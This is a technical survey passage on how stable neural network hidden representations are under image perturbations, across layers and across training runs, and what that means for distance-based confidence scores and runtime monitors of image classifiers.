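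Neural collapse also removes some of the differences between distance scores. If all stored vectors of a class coincide, the distance to the nearest neighbour in that class equals the distance to the class mean. The number of neighbours used also makes no difference, provided the class has at least that many stored vectors. The Mahalanobis distance becomes unstable because it divides by a spread close to zero.

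## Hidden representations that shift when the input changes slightly

*Representation instability* means that a small change to an input changes its hidden representation or its neighbours. For example, saving a photograph at a slightly lower quality changes many pixel values by amounts that nobody can see. The right class stays the same, and usually the network's answer does too. When it does, the answers for the two copies are either both right or both wrong. If a distance score rates one answer reliable and the other unreliable, the difference has nothing to do with correctness. The position of a hidden representation is therefore weak evidence about the answer if such a small change can move it.

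Measuring instability requires a scale. Let $x'$ be a slightly altered copy of $x$, let $s$ be the typical distance between a stored vector and its nearest neighbour in the reference set, and let $N_k(x)$ be the $k$ nearest neighbours of $x$. Two simple measures are

$$\delta = \frac{\lVert \phi(x')-\phi(x)\rVert}{s} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tau = 1-\frac{|N_k(x)\cap N_k(x')|}{k}$$

The shift in a hidden representation can be measured by the distance it moves relative to the spacing of the training points, and by the share of its nearest neighbours that change.

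In the earlier example with two hidden units, class A had the stored vectors (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), and class B had (4,4), (5,4) and (4,5). Each stored vector is 1 away from its nearest neighbour, so $s$ is 1. Suppose a slight blur raises the second activation of two inputs by 1, moving the first from (1,1) to (1,2) and the second from (2.5,2) to (2.5,3). Then $\delta$ is 1 for both. With $k=3$, the first input keeps its three neighbours, all from class A. The second has two neighbours from A and one from B before the blur, and three from B afterwards. Two of its three neighbours have been replaced, so $\tau$ is 0.67.

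A high $\tau$ isn't always harmful. In a tight cluster of a single class, a tiny movement can replace every neighbour, but the new neighbours belong to the same class, so a score that counts classes stays the same.

Dividing by the spacing also removes the arbitrary overall scale of raw distances. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, points out that a network's hidden activations can change while the network computes exactly the same function. For example, doubling every activation in the penultimate layer and halving the weights in $W$ doubles every distance but leaves every answer and the ratio $\delta$ unchanged. Doubling only one unit's activation and halving its weights can still change both $\delta$ and the neighbours. It does not change the Mahalanobis distance, because the covariance matrix changes along with the activations.

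### Near-duplicates with distant vectors

In *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016) showed that ordinary image processing can greatly change a network's representation of an image. They used a network that turns each image into a vector of 64 numbers, trained so that similar images have nearby vectors. They paired 650,000 images from the web with copies compressed as JPEGs at quality level 50. In 76 percent of the pairs, the two vectors were less than 0.1 apart. Some of the other pairs were much farther apart, and in one example a picture and its copy were about as far apart as two different pictures.

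In one example, two neighbouring video frames of a fox look identical to a person, but a classifier gave "fox" a score of 27 percent for one and 63 percent for the other. These class scores don't show how far the hidden vector moved. It must have changed, since the scores depend on it, but a small change in a direction that strongly affects the scores could have been enough.

Zheng and colleagues' remedy, *stability training*, adds a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

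$$L = L_0(x) + \alpha\,\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert$$

Here $L_0$ is the error on the original task, $f(x)$ is the network's vector, $x'$ is a copy of $x$ with random noise added to every pixel, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the second term. For classifiers, that term compares class probabilities instead of vectors. The network has to solve the task only for the clean image, but it must produce a similar output for the noisy copy. Adding noisy copies to the training data instead lowered the network's score for ranking similar images from 7,312 to as low as 5,065, whereas stability training raised it to 7,368.

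After stability training, 86 percent of the JPEG pairs were less than 0.1 apart. The classifier's accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed for the original images (from 77.8 to 77.9 percent), but it rose from 61.1 to 67.9 percent for images heavily compressed at quality level 10. These tests measure accuracy and near-duplicate detection, not whether a distance score would rank right and wrong answers better in the stabilised network.

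### Compression, blur and cameras in newer networks

Many newer classifiers add a simple classification step to a large pretrained network, so the pretrained network's output vector serves as the penultimate layer. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how far these vectors move in six networks. Four are from OpenAI's CLIP family, trained on 400 million images paired with text, and two are versions of Meta's DINOv2. The researchers altered each picture in nine ways, with five settings for each. For each kind of alteration, they found the smallest ball that contains the vectors of all the copies of a picture. Since every vector has length 1, the ball's radius lies between 0 (no movement) and 1.

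For JPEG compression of ImageNet pictures, the average radius was 0.084 in a CLIP network and 0.038 in a DINOv2 network of the same design and size. For defocus blur, it was 0.108 for CLIP and 0.146 for DINOv2, so neither network was more stable for both. The radius is also not adjusted for the distance between the vectors of different pictures. A radius of 0.084 could include many other pictures' vectors in a network that packs them closely together, but none in a network that spreads them out.

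The alterations reduced accuracy on ImageNet by different amounts:

| Alteration | CLIP ViT-L/14 | DINOv2 ViT-g/14 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 86.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 66.0% | 85.7% |
| JPEG compression | 65.1% | 84.6% |
| Defocus blur | 60.1% | 82.2% |
| Glass blur | 59.0% | 82.9% |

Liu, Jiang and colleagues found that accuracy on the altered copies falls roughly linearly as a picture's radius grows. The match between movement and accuracy is imperfect, since defocus blur moved CLIP's vectors most but glass blur reduced its accuracy most. If a picture's copies scatter widely, some are likely to be misclassified, but the original may still be classified correctly.

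Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, studied changes in the neighbours instead. They tested 47 networks for traces of how a picture was taken and processed, including traces that are often invisible. For Flickr photographs, they measured how many of a picture's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or other). The share was 70.0 percent for a CLIP network, 54.1 percent for a DINOv2 network and 53.1 percent for a transformer trained on labelled images. If both types were equally common and camera type had no influence, the share would be about 50 percent. Some of the excess could come from content, since people may photograph different things with their phones.

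A second collection rules out that explanation. It contains 730 pairs of photographs that show the same object or scene under the same conditions, one taken with a smartphone and one with an older digital camera. Ramos and colleagues took one photograph of a pair as the query and searched for its match among photographs of different scenes. Some networks almost always ranked the match first when the photographs of different scenes came from the other type of camera than the query. When they came from the same type as the query, such a network's success rate could drop below 85 percent. In the failed searches, a photograph of a different scene taken with a similar camera was closer to the query than the match was.

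The effect of these shifts on a classification depends on the reference set. Ramos and colleagues classified ImageNet pictures by their ten nearest neighbours and varied how the training pictures were processed. Accuracy dropped only slightly when all the training pictures were processed differently from the test picture, but for some networks it changed much more when the processing was correlated with the class. JPEG compression had the largest effect. If a reference set contains cats photographed with phones and dogs photographed with older cameras, a dog photographed with a phone may be too close to the cats, and a distance score may wrongly support the answer "cat". An engineer can reduce this risk by using the same mix of cameras and file formats for every class in the reference set.

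CLIP and similar networks trained on images and text were the most sensitive, and networks trained on images alone, without labels, were the least. Ramos and colleagues suspect that the image-only networks benefit from strongly and artificially altering the training images. They trained a CLIP-type network with and without such alterations, and the alterations reduced the traces. Liu, Jiang and colleagues made a CLIP network more stable by training it to keep the vectors of original and compressed pictures close together, with almost no change in its accuracy on unaltered pictures.

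A change of viewpoint is less trivial than compression, but the object still stays the same. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) examines this natural variation and reports some instability in every pretrained network it covers. Hidden vectors alone were enough to partly separate unstable views from stable ones, though the separation was far cleaner for synthetic images. A user might therefore be able to recognise some unstable inputs without producing altered copies.

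### How rotation breaks up a class

The measures so far follow one input at a time. Kotyan, Ueda and Vargas (2023), in *k\* Distribution*, describe how a whole class is arranged. For each image, they sort all the other images by distance. The rank of the first one from a different class is the image's $k^*$ value. If a cat's nearest neighbours are three cats and then a dog, $k^*$ is 4. Dividing by the number of images in the class makes classes of different sizes comparable. With 50 images per class, the result ranges from 0.02, when the nearest neighbour belongs to another class, to 1, when all 49 other members of the class come first.

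The *$k^*$ distribution* of a class is the collection of these values. Kotyan and colleagues distinguish three patterns by its skewness, which measures how lopsided the distribution is:

- In a *fractured* class, most values are low because the class is split into small groups with other classes in between (skewness above 0.5).
- In an *overlapped* class, the values are spread fairly evenly, because some images lie deep inside the class and others lie where it mixes with another class (skewness between −0.5 and 0.5).
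- In a *clustered* class, most values are high because the images form one group (skewness below −0.5).

They applied this to a ResNet-50 and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, first upright and then rotated:

| Pattern | Classes, upright | Accuracy, upright | Classes, rotated by 30° | Accuracy, rotated by 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractured | 935 | 74.9% | 983 | 53.3% |
| Overlapped | 56 | 94.0% | 15 | 86.5% |
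| Clustered | 9 | 97.1% | 2 | 92.0% |

Kotyan and colleagues assigned the patterns again after rotating the images, so the two clustered classes in the rotated set are the ones whose rotated images still formed a single group. Their high accuracy is therefore unsurprising, and it is not evidence that clustered classes withstand rotation better.

Their results for six broader classes, with 80 images each, allow a better comparison, because the pattern of each class before the rotation is known:

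| Class | Pattern when upright | Accuracy, upright | Accuracy, rotated by 30° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | Clustered | 100% | 49% |
| Elephant | Clustered | 99% | 46% |
| Car | Overlapped | 94% | 64% |
| Truck | Overlapped | 99% | 68% |
| Bicycle | Fractured | 98% | 71% |
| Dog | Fractured | 95% | 65% |

The two clustered classes lost the most accuracy, and all six classes were fractured after the rotation. Six classes are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that a compact cluster of ordinary images does not guarantee stability. An upright airplane deep inside its cluster would get a good distance score, even though the network would misclassify it about half the time after a 30-degree turn.

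Kotyan and colleagues warn that the $k^*$ distribution does not measure accuracy, since a class split into several well-separated groups can still be easy to classify. The measure also ignores how far away the neighbours are. The upright figures come from the class scores, and in the layer just before those scores, the same network had 837 fractured, 157 overlapped and 6 clustered classes.

### Instability as a predictor of errors

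Duch's noisy copies of satellite data had already shown that some correct answers are fragile. If wrong answers are more fragile than right ones, an engineer could use an input's instability to judge whether to trust the answer. Experiments in *APEX* (2026) give some reason to expect this. They add noise to a network's activations and record how much it takes to change the predicted class. On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, irregular examples and those that networks tend to memorise changed class under much less noise than typical ones. But an irregular example isn't necessarily misclassified, and an answer that changes easily often has a low MSP anyway.

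Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, directly tested whether instability adds information beyond MSP. They applied six mild alterations to each image: rotation, brightness, contrast, noise, blur and JPEG compression. Their *consistency score* is the average of two numbers: the share of alterations that leave the predicted class unchanged, and 1 minus the average change in MSP. If five of the six alterations leave the class unchanged and MSP changes by 0.1 on average, the score is (0.83 + 0.90)/2, or about 0.87.

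On unaltered test images, the consistency score was worse than MSP at detecting errors in every family of networks. For convolutional networks with fixed pretrained weights, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, although it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

Kalita and Singh explain this with a short proof. Let the *margin* $\gamma$ be the gap between the two highest class scores, and let $\Delta$ be the list of changes in the class scores after an alteration. For the predicted class to change, a rival has to make up a gap of at least $\gamma$, so the leader's fall and the rival's rise must add up to at least $\gamma$. Two entries of a list can't add up to more than $\sqrt2$ times its length $\lVert\Delta\rVert$, which gives

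$$\gamma \le \sqrt2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

The picture with scores of 1 for airplane, 4 for cat and 0 for truck has a margin of 3, so its class can change only if the vector of score changes has a length of at least 2.12. Lowering the cat score by 1.5 and raising the airplane score by 1.5 is just enough.

A change of class therefore depends on the margin and on how far the scores move. The margin can be computed from the unaltered image, so consistency adds information only if the scores move farther for wrong answers than for right ones with similar margins. Kalita and Singh compared such answers and found almost no difference in how far the scores moved, which predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515.

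The same inequality lets an engineer judge stability without altering the new image. The engineer instead alters a set of calibration images, which need no labels, and computes $\sqrt2$ times the largest movement for each. With 99 calibration images and a limit of 5 percent, the threshold is the 95th smallest of these values. The software certifies a new image as stable if its margin exceeds the threshold. If new images come from the same source as the calibration images, the chance that an image is certified and one of the alterations still changes its class is at most 5 percent. The guarantee held in all 84 runs, but a stable answer can still be wrong. On OCTMNIST, a set of retinal scans, many wrong answers were stable, even after Kalita and Singh retrained the whole network.

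Consistency was more useful when the input had made the network's confidence unreliable. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, it ranked the answers better than the margin did, and the gain was larger where MSP was more overconfident. It did not show this gain on new kinds of alteration, so a user would have to know which kind to expect.

These tests measure movement in the class scores, but a hidden vector can also move in directions that barely affect those scores. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) proposes a ratio that compares the part of the movement that affects the final layer's output with the movement of the whole hidden vector. The ratio is 1 if all of the movement affects the output, and lower if some of it does not. Kalita and Singh's result does not rule out that the rest of the movement predicts errors, but measuring it is unlikely to help much, because Shin and Kim found that most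 directions that do not affect MSP are probably unrelated to errors.

Counting changes of class can also miss a gradual loss of support for the predicted class. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found that, in networks that process both images and text, increasing noise steadily reduced the margin even when the answer stayed the same. A score based on the margin would show this decline before the answer changes.

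### Deliberate manipulation

Distance scores do not by themselves protect against an adversary. Unlike random noise or compression, an adversary can aim for a particular result by altering an input so that its hidden representation lies close to another class's training data. The network then gives a wrong answer, and the distance score makes that answer look reliable because the neighbouring training examples belong to the same wrong class.

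They can still detect some attacks that are not designed to evade the score. Armenta compared the penultimate layer with another description of how a network processes its input, using an older convolutional network for CIFAR-10. The penultimate layer was better at detecting each of the 16 attacks. Kalita and Singh's consistency score separated unaltered images from those manipulated by fixed attacks with an AUROC of 0.83. MSP reached only 0.37 because the manipulated images usually had higher confidence.

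Such results are weak evidence of how well a score works against an adversary who knows the user relies on it. Kalita and Singh note that detectors that seem to work against fixed attacks often fail against such an adversary. Attacks could evade their own detector too, although they then succeeded much less often. Papernot and McDaniel had also found that attacks designed against DkNN could change its answers. If someone has a motive to cause misclassifications, the user needs safeguards that do not depend on the hidden representation, such as control over who can submit or alter images.

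## Hidden representations that differ between layers and training runs

An engineer can also look for instability without altering the input. They can check whether the class of the input's neighbours stays the same from layer to layer of a single network. They can also retrain the network from different random starting weights and check whether the input still has the same neighbours.

### The layer where the neighbours settle on a class

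Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, find the 30 training images nearest to an input and let them vote on its class. They repeat the search and the vote at the input, after each of several layers, and after the softmax step. The input's *prediction depth* is the earliest layer from which the vote always matches the network's final answer.

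Suppose a network with four hidden layers classifies a picture as a cat. The majority vote among the picture's neighbours is "truck" at the input, "cat" after layer 1, "truck" after layer 2, and "cat" from layer 3 onwards. The prediction depth is 3 rather than 1, because the vote changes back to "truck" after layer 2. DkNN adds up the neighbours' votes from all layers, whereas prediction depth records only where the majority stops changing.

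Baldock and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a VGG16 and a perceptron with seven hidden layers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. For each combination of architecture and dataset, they trained 250 networks, each without a random tenth of the training images, so each image was left out about 25 times. They compared an image's average depth in the networks that had not trained on it with the share of those networks that gave the most common answer. Images with a low average depth received the same answer from nearly every network. The lowest agreement at a given depth fell roughly linearly as depth increased.

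A user normally has only one network, so another of their experiments is more relevant. They trained 25 networks on all the training images, measured prediction depth in one, and measured agreement among the other 24. Depth in the one network still predicted how well the others agreed, so an engineer can estimate from a single network how much an answer depends on the random start. Answers that settled in early layers were also more often correct.

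These results are averages over all images with the same prediction depth. Baldock and colleagues don't report an AUROC for individual answers or a comparison with MSP. Prediction depth also shares considerable information with the network's outputs. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, its correlation with the logarithm of the margin between the top two class scores was −0.70, and the margin takes far less computation.

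Networks also settle on some wrong answers in early layers. Baldock and colleagues compared each image's prediction depth in networks that had trained on it and in networks that had not. One group of images had a low depth when left out of training and a high depth when included. When these images were left out, the networks nearly always misclassified them and mostly chose the same wrong class. In CIFAR-10, the group includes birds flying against a blue sky, which resemble airplanes. Neither prediction depth nor retraining would reveal such an error.

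Other images showed the opposite pattern, with a high depth when left out of training and a low depth when included. For the 100 most extreme cases in CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 was right only 25 percent of the time, but a neighbour vote in layer 4 was right 98 percent of the time. An image has a low depth in training if its neighbours in the early layers already belong to its labelled class, so Baldock and colleagues had in effect selected images for which an early vote would be right, which makes the 98 percent less impressive. A user can't make this selection for a new image, because it requires the true label.

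Prediction depth also depends on how the network was trained. Baldock and colleagues used a training method that stops rewarding the network once an answer is correct, so the margins stayed tiny. Neighbour votes on the training images then became accurate only in the last layers. A depth that suggests an unreliable classification in one network may be normal in another, so engineers have to set any threshold separately for each network.

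### How class clusters form across the layers

The networks in these experiments are fairly shallow. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, a doctoral thesis dated 2022, examines a ResNet-152, which has 152 layers and was trained on ImageNet. Doimo estimates how densely the images are packed around each hidden representation. In its simplest form, the estimate is

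$$\rho(x) = \frac{k}{N\,\omega_d\, r_k(x)^d}$$

where $N$ is the number of images, $r_k(x)$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour, and $\omega_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. The number $d$ is the *intrinsic dimension*, the number of directions in which the data really vary, which is usually far smaller than the number of activations. Within one layer, this density ranks inputs in the same order as the nearest-neighbour distance. Doimo uses it to find *density peaks*, places where the images are packed more tightly than in their surroundings.

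At layer 34, all the images formed a single peak, because the early layers had removed patterns that don't help with classification. By layer 97 there were two peaks, one for animals and one for objects. Peaks for the final classes appeared only around layer 140. Most of the change in the images' neighbours happened in a few layers near the output.

This helps explain why disagreement among neighbours in an early layer is weak evidence of an error. In a network like this one, prediction depths would probably cluster near the output and separate the images less well than in a shallow network. Baldock and colleagues expected their results to hold for larger networks but did not test this.

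The pattern differs in other kinds of network. In a Vision Transformer, the peaks formed more gradually and were already present in the middle layers. In iGPT, a network trained without labels to generate images, the peaks did not match the ImageNet classes, but in the middle layers an image's nearest neighbours often belonged to its own class. The best layer for a neighbour vote therefore depends on the network's design and what it was trained to do.

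### Spectral drift between layers

Arunan J (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, compares consecutive layers without using neighbours. The method treats the activations $A_k$ of layer $k$ as a set of signals and applies a short-time Fourier transform $\mathcal F$, which splits each signal into frequencies within short windows. *Spectral drift* is the distance between the results for two consecutive layers:

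$$D_k = \lVert \mathcal F(A_k) - \mathcal F(A_{k+1}) \rVert$$

Arunan J hypothesizes that drift is higher when the network is about to misclassify an input. In a ResNet-50 with 94 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, the mean drift was 6.99 for wrong answers and 6.86 for right ones, with a standard deviation of about 1 in both groups. The paper reports a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations (Cohen's $d$). With 10,000 images, this difference is statistically significant, but it is almost useless for judging one image. If drift is normally distributed in both groups, a $d$ of 0.16 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.545.

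Arunan J then trained a separate detector network on frequency features, wavelet features (which split a signal by scale) and simple statistics from five layers. Over three random starts, the detector's AUROC was 90.9, 50.0 and 96.2 percent, so one of the three detectors did no better than guessing. The mean was 79.0 percent, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. A version for a ResNet-18 reached only 51.9 percent.

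Even the successful detectors are poor evidence for spectral drift. When Arunan J removed the frequency features from one of them, its AUROC rose from 90.9 to 95.8 percent. Arunan J suggests that differences in training length may explain the rise. Each variant used only one random start, so a change of a few points is weak evidence that the features help or hurt.

The comparison with other methods is also doubtful. The paper reports an AUROC of 50.5 percent for MSP, far below the 92 percent or more that Gogulapati and Jaeger and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. The evaluation probably contains a mistake, because it would be very strange for MSP to carry no information about errors in a network that is right 94 percent of the time. The detector also learned from misclassified images in the validation set, the same set used for the reported results, and the paper doesn't describe keeping the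 detector's training and test images separate.

### Training the same network again

Comparing training runs is an older idea. In *New Algorithm to Investigate Neural Networks* (1996), Berg studied a small particle-physics network that separates collisions producing top quarks from background events. The network has four inputs, five hidden units and 31 adjustable parameters. Berg searched for many different parameter settings that work about equally well. He moved randomly between settings with high and low error, then used a standard method to reduce the error further, starting from 20 of the best points.

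The resulting 20 networks had nearly the same mean squared error on the 5,000 training examples, between 0.116 and 0.120. However, the parameters of two networks differed on average by 0.295 of the allowed range, almost as much as random values would (0.333). Their outputs, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by only 0.036 on average.

Although the networks agreed closely overall, the output differed by 0.1 or more between two networks on average for about 2 percent of the examples. The largest difference was 0.91, where one network classified the example as almost certainly a top quark and another as almost certainly background. Berg proposed combining the networks by taking the least favourable output for each example, and advised against relying on the most extreme outputs. Berg compared outputs, not hidden representations, and did not check whether the unstable examples were the misclassified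 ones.

Berg's networks show that very different parameters can produce almost the same answers. Very different hidden representations can too, so an engineer can't measure instability by subtracting an input's vector in one network from its vector in another. In the two-unit example from earlier, suppose a second training run produces the same arrangement turned by 90 degrees, so that $(a,b)$ becomes $(-b,a)$. If the weights in $W$ turn as well, every class score stays the same. The input at (1,1) moves to (−1,1), a distance of 2, and the input at (10,10) moves to (−10,10), a distance of 20. Neither movement is a sign of instability, because every input has the same neighbours at the same distances as before.

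Park, Julistiono and colleagues (2023) prove in *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models* that an input's vectors in several networks can differ by any amount while the classifiers built on them give identical answers. Two networks can also have different numbers of hidden units, in which case their vectors can't be subtracted. Comparing an input's neighbours in each network avoids both problems, because distances are measured only within a network and the resulting lists are drawn from the same set of reference images.

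### Images that change neighbours between runs

Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, measure how similarly two networks place one image. For image $i$, they list its similarity to every image in the test set, using the dot product of the hidden representations after subtracting the mean. If $K_i$ is the list from one network and $K'_i$ the list from the other, the score is the cosine of the angle between the lists:

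$$\text{PNKA}(i) = \frac{K_i\cdot K'_i}{\lVert K_i\rVert\,\lVert K'_i\rVert}$$

Suppose an image's similarities to three images are 5, 3 and −2 in one network and 10, 6 and −4 in another. The score comparing the two lists is 1 because they differ only in scale. If the second list were −1, 4 and 3, the score would be 0.03. Rotating all of a network's hidden vectors together doesn't change the score. The score uses similarities to all images, not just the closest ones, but Kolling and colleagues found that images with higher scores also had more of the same nearest neighbours in both networks.

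One study trained pairs of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random initialization, and compared their penultimate layers. The average similarity score over the 10,000 test images was 0.925. On average, about 710 images scored below 0.85, and the two networks' predictions differed most often on images with low scores. Blurred, distorted and adversarial images also scored lower than unaltered ones.

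Kolling and colleagues conclude that images with low scores are more likely to be misclassified. Their evidence supports this, but it is hard to say how strongly, because they counted an image as correctly classified only if all six of their networks were right. When two networks disagree about an image, at least one is wrong, so the image counts as misclassified. The link they found between low scores and errors is therefore partly a link between low scores and disagreement.

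Kolling and colleagues present the result as two histograms, one for correctly classified images and one for the rest. Each is scaled to 100 percent, so they don't show what share of the low-scoring images was misclassified. The networks' accuracies do put an upper limit on that share. Each network misclassified about 500 test images, so at least roughly 200 of the 710 images with scores below 0.85 were classified correctly. Kolling and colleagues give no AUROC and no comparison with MSP.

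On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18's average score was only 0.733. With a hundred classes, an image's position depends much more on the random start, and a threshold of 0.85 would flag most of the test set.

### Neighbours across pretrained networks

Park and colleagues consider a network that has learned from unlabelled images but has no classifier yet, so MSP can't be computed. They want to know which inputs the network represents well, and they call an input's representation reliable if classifiers built on the network's representations tend to be accurate for that input across many tasks.

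Their score, *neighbourhood consistency*, finds an input's $k$ nearest neighbours among the same reference images in each of $M$ networks. For each pair of networks, it divides the number of neighbours they share by the number of different neighbours they have between them, then averages over all pairs (apart from a constant factor):

$$\text{NC}(x) = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{|N_i(x)\cap N_j(x)|}{|N_i(x)\cup N_j(x)|}$$

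If two networks each find three neighbours and share two of them, there are four different neighbours in total and the pair contributes 0.5.

The score has a theoretical justification. Suppose one reference image $x_r$ lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of the new input in every network, and the classifiers' outputs change by at most $L$ times the change in the hidden representation. If $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the classifiers' outputs for $x_r$, then the standard deviation for the new input is at most

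$$\sqrt2\,L\,\epsilon + \sigma_r$$

With $L=1$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\sigma_r=0.05$, the limit is about 0.19. If a neighbour stays close in every network, the classifiers must therefore roughly agree, but they could all make the same mistake, as with the birds that look like airplanes.

To test the score, Park and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starts for each combination of architecture, data set and training method. They used ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and three methods that learn without labels (SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo). They searched for the 100 nearest neighbours among 5,000 randomly chosen training images. They then trained a classifier for every pair of classes, averaged the ten networks' predictions, and measured the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the averaged probabilities and the right answer.

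The table shows, for ResNet-18, how well three measures ranked the test images by this error. The values are Kendall's $\tau$, the share of image pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. A positive value means that images rated as more reliable tended to have smaller errors.

| Training method and data | Neighbourhood consistency | Distance to nearest neighbour | Variance of raw vectors |
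|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, CIFAR-10 | 0.326 | 0.254 | −0.046 |
| SimCLR, CIFAR-100 | 0.259 | 0.064 | −0.171 |
| BYOL, CIFAR-10 | 0.183 | 0.039 | 0.100 |
| BYOL, CIFAR-100 | 0.175 | −0.071 | −0.128 |
| MoCo, CIFAR-10 | 0.365 | 0.309 | 0.032 |
| MoCo, CIFAR-100 | 0.313 | 0.193 | −0.158 |

Inputs with unstable neighbours tended to have larger errors in every case. The relation is moderate, since a $\tau$ of 0.326 means that the two rankings agree on about 66 percent of pairs. Neighbourhood consistency was more dependable than distance, though not always better. For example, with ResNet-50, MoCo and CIFAR-10, distance reached 0.340 and neighbourhood consistency 0.324. The variance of the raw vectors was nearly useless, as expected from the rotation argument. Park and colleagues measured the size of the error, not how often the classifiers chose the wrong class, so the results are only indirect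 evidence about misclassification.

Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, compared three networks that differ in more than their random start: CLIP, DINOv2 and a transformer trained on labelled images. They measured how many of an image's 50 nearest neighbours in CLIP were also among its 50 nearest neighbours in the other two. They also added a simple classifier to CLIP for each of nine image collections. Images with fewer shared neighbours tended to have higher (worse) Brier scores in every collection, but the correlation was weak, with an average $\tau$ of 0.18. One reason may be that the networks learned from different data for different purposes, so they can group the same picture with different images without any of them representing it badly.

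Ma and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the disagreement from the CLIP vector alone. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.74 with the measured values on new ImageNet pictures, but only 0.39 on images with the strongest noise. The predicted disagreement tracked classification errors slightly better than the measured disagreement did, with an average $\tau$ of 0.21. Ma and colleagues suggest that training filtered out some noise in the measurements. The predictor may instead have mainly learned to recognise difficult kinds of image, in which case comparing networks is only an indirect way to find them.

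### A usable warning and its cost

An image's position in a hidden layer is weaker evidence of a reliable classification when its surroundings change between training runs. On CIFAR-10, most images have nearly the same surroundings in every run, so a distance score from one network depends little on its random start. For the few hundred images whose surroundings differ greatly, another run could have produced a very different distance score, so a good score from a single network deserves less trust.

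Unstable neighbours are also a reason to doubt an answer, because instability was correlated with larger errors in Park and colleagues' tests and with disagreement in Kolling and colleagues' tests. Stable neighbours are only weak evidence that an answer is right, since networks trained in the same way often make the same mistakes.

The warning is less clearly useful once the network can classify, because an engineer who has trained several classifiers can compare their answers or average their probabilities without storing any hidden representations. Kolling and colleagues and Ma and colleagues don't compare neighbour agreement with this simpler method, and the alternative measures in the table above all use hidden vectors. Neighbourhood consistency is most useful for judging a pretrained network before anyone knows which classes it will have to distinguish, which is what Park and colleagues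 designed it for.

The computing resources needed depend mainly on the size of the networks. Kolling and colleagues trained 36 networks on small pictures in about two days of graphics-card time, or 80 minutes per network. Most users can't repeat the training of a large pretrained network ten times. Every new input also has to pass through all the networks, and each network needs its own reference set. Ten ResNet-18 networks with 5,000 reference images each require storing 25.6 million numbers, as many as one network with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

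Park and colleagues avoid retraining by adding random noise to the weights of one trained network to create slightly different copies. With too little noise all the copies find the same neighbours, and with too much the neighbours become random, so Park and colleagues choose the amount that spreads the scores out most. Each copy still has to process every input, which Ma and colleagues' predictor makes unnecessary. The predictor takes 5 milliseconds per image once the CLIP vector is available, compared with 21 for the faster of two direct measurements, and needs 5 megabytes of storage instead of about 10,000. The engineer needs several networks only to train the predictor.

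## Monitoring classifiers in use

Comparing several networks multiplies the computation for every input. A *runtime monitor* avoids this by checking only the classifier already in use. It compares the hidden representation of each new input with a stored summary of the training data, and raises a warning if it finds nothing similar. A car could respond by relying on another sensor, and a factory robot could call a person. The summaries are much cruder than a full reference set, so they are small and quick to check.

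### Recording which units are active

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, proposed a monitor that ignores the size of each activation and records only whether a hidden unit, or neuron, is on or off. Their networks use ReLUs, so a unit is on if its output is above zero. An engineer builds the monitor after training, in four steps:

1. Run the training inputs through the finished network and keep those it classifies correctly.
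2. For each of these, write a 1 for every active unit in a layer near the output and a 0 for every inactive one.
3. Collect the patterns separately for each class.
4. Choose a number $\gamma$, and add every pattern that differs from a collected one in at most $\gamma$ units.

When the network classifies a new input, the monitor looks up the set for the predicted class and warns if the new pattern is not in it.

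Suppose the layer has four units, and the correctly classified cats produced only the patterns 1100 and 1110. A new picture that the network classifies as a cat has the activations (1.9, 0, 0.2, 0), so its pattern is 1010. This differs from 1110 in one unit, so the monitor warns if $\gamma$ is 0 but not if it is 1. Another picture classified as a cat has the pattern 0011, which differs from 1110 in three units, so the monitor warns even if $\gamma$ is 2. But when $\gamma$ is 2, the cat set contains 14 of the 16 possible patterns, so the monitor would hardly ever warn.

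The method resembles Vaughn and colleagues' knowledge bounds but adds a tolerance. Ji and colleagues later used the same on-off patterns, which correspond to a network's linear regions, to compute a graded score.

Cheng and colleagues store the patterns in a *binary decision diagram*, a compact representation of a set of bit strings. The diagram can handle about 200 units in practice. For larger layers, they monitor only the units that most influence the class score. In the penultimate layer, these are the units with the largest weights.

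They tested the monitor on MNIST digits, using a layer of 40 units, and on GTSRB traffic signs. For the traffic signs, they built a monitor only for the stop sign, using 21 of the layer's 84 units. The counts in the last column are calculated from the published percentages, which are consistent with totals of 10,000 digits and 240 traffic-sign images.

| Images | $\gamma$ | Inputs that triggered a warning | Warnings that were real errors | Errors flagged |
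|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 82 |
| MNIST | 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 44 |
| MNIST | 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 19 |
| Stop sign | 0 | 32.9% | 10.1% | 8 |
| Stop sign | 1 | 15.0% | 19.4% | 7 |
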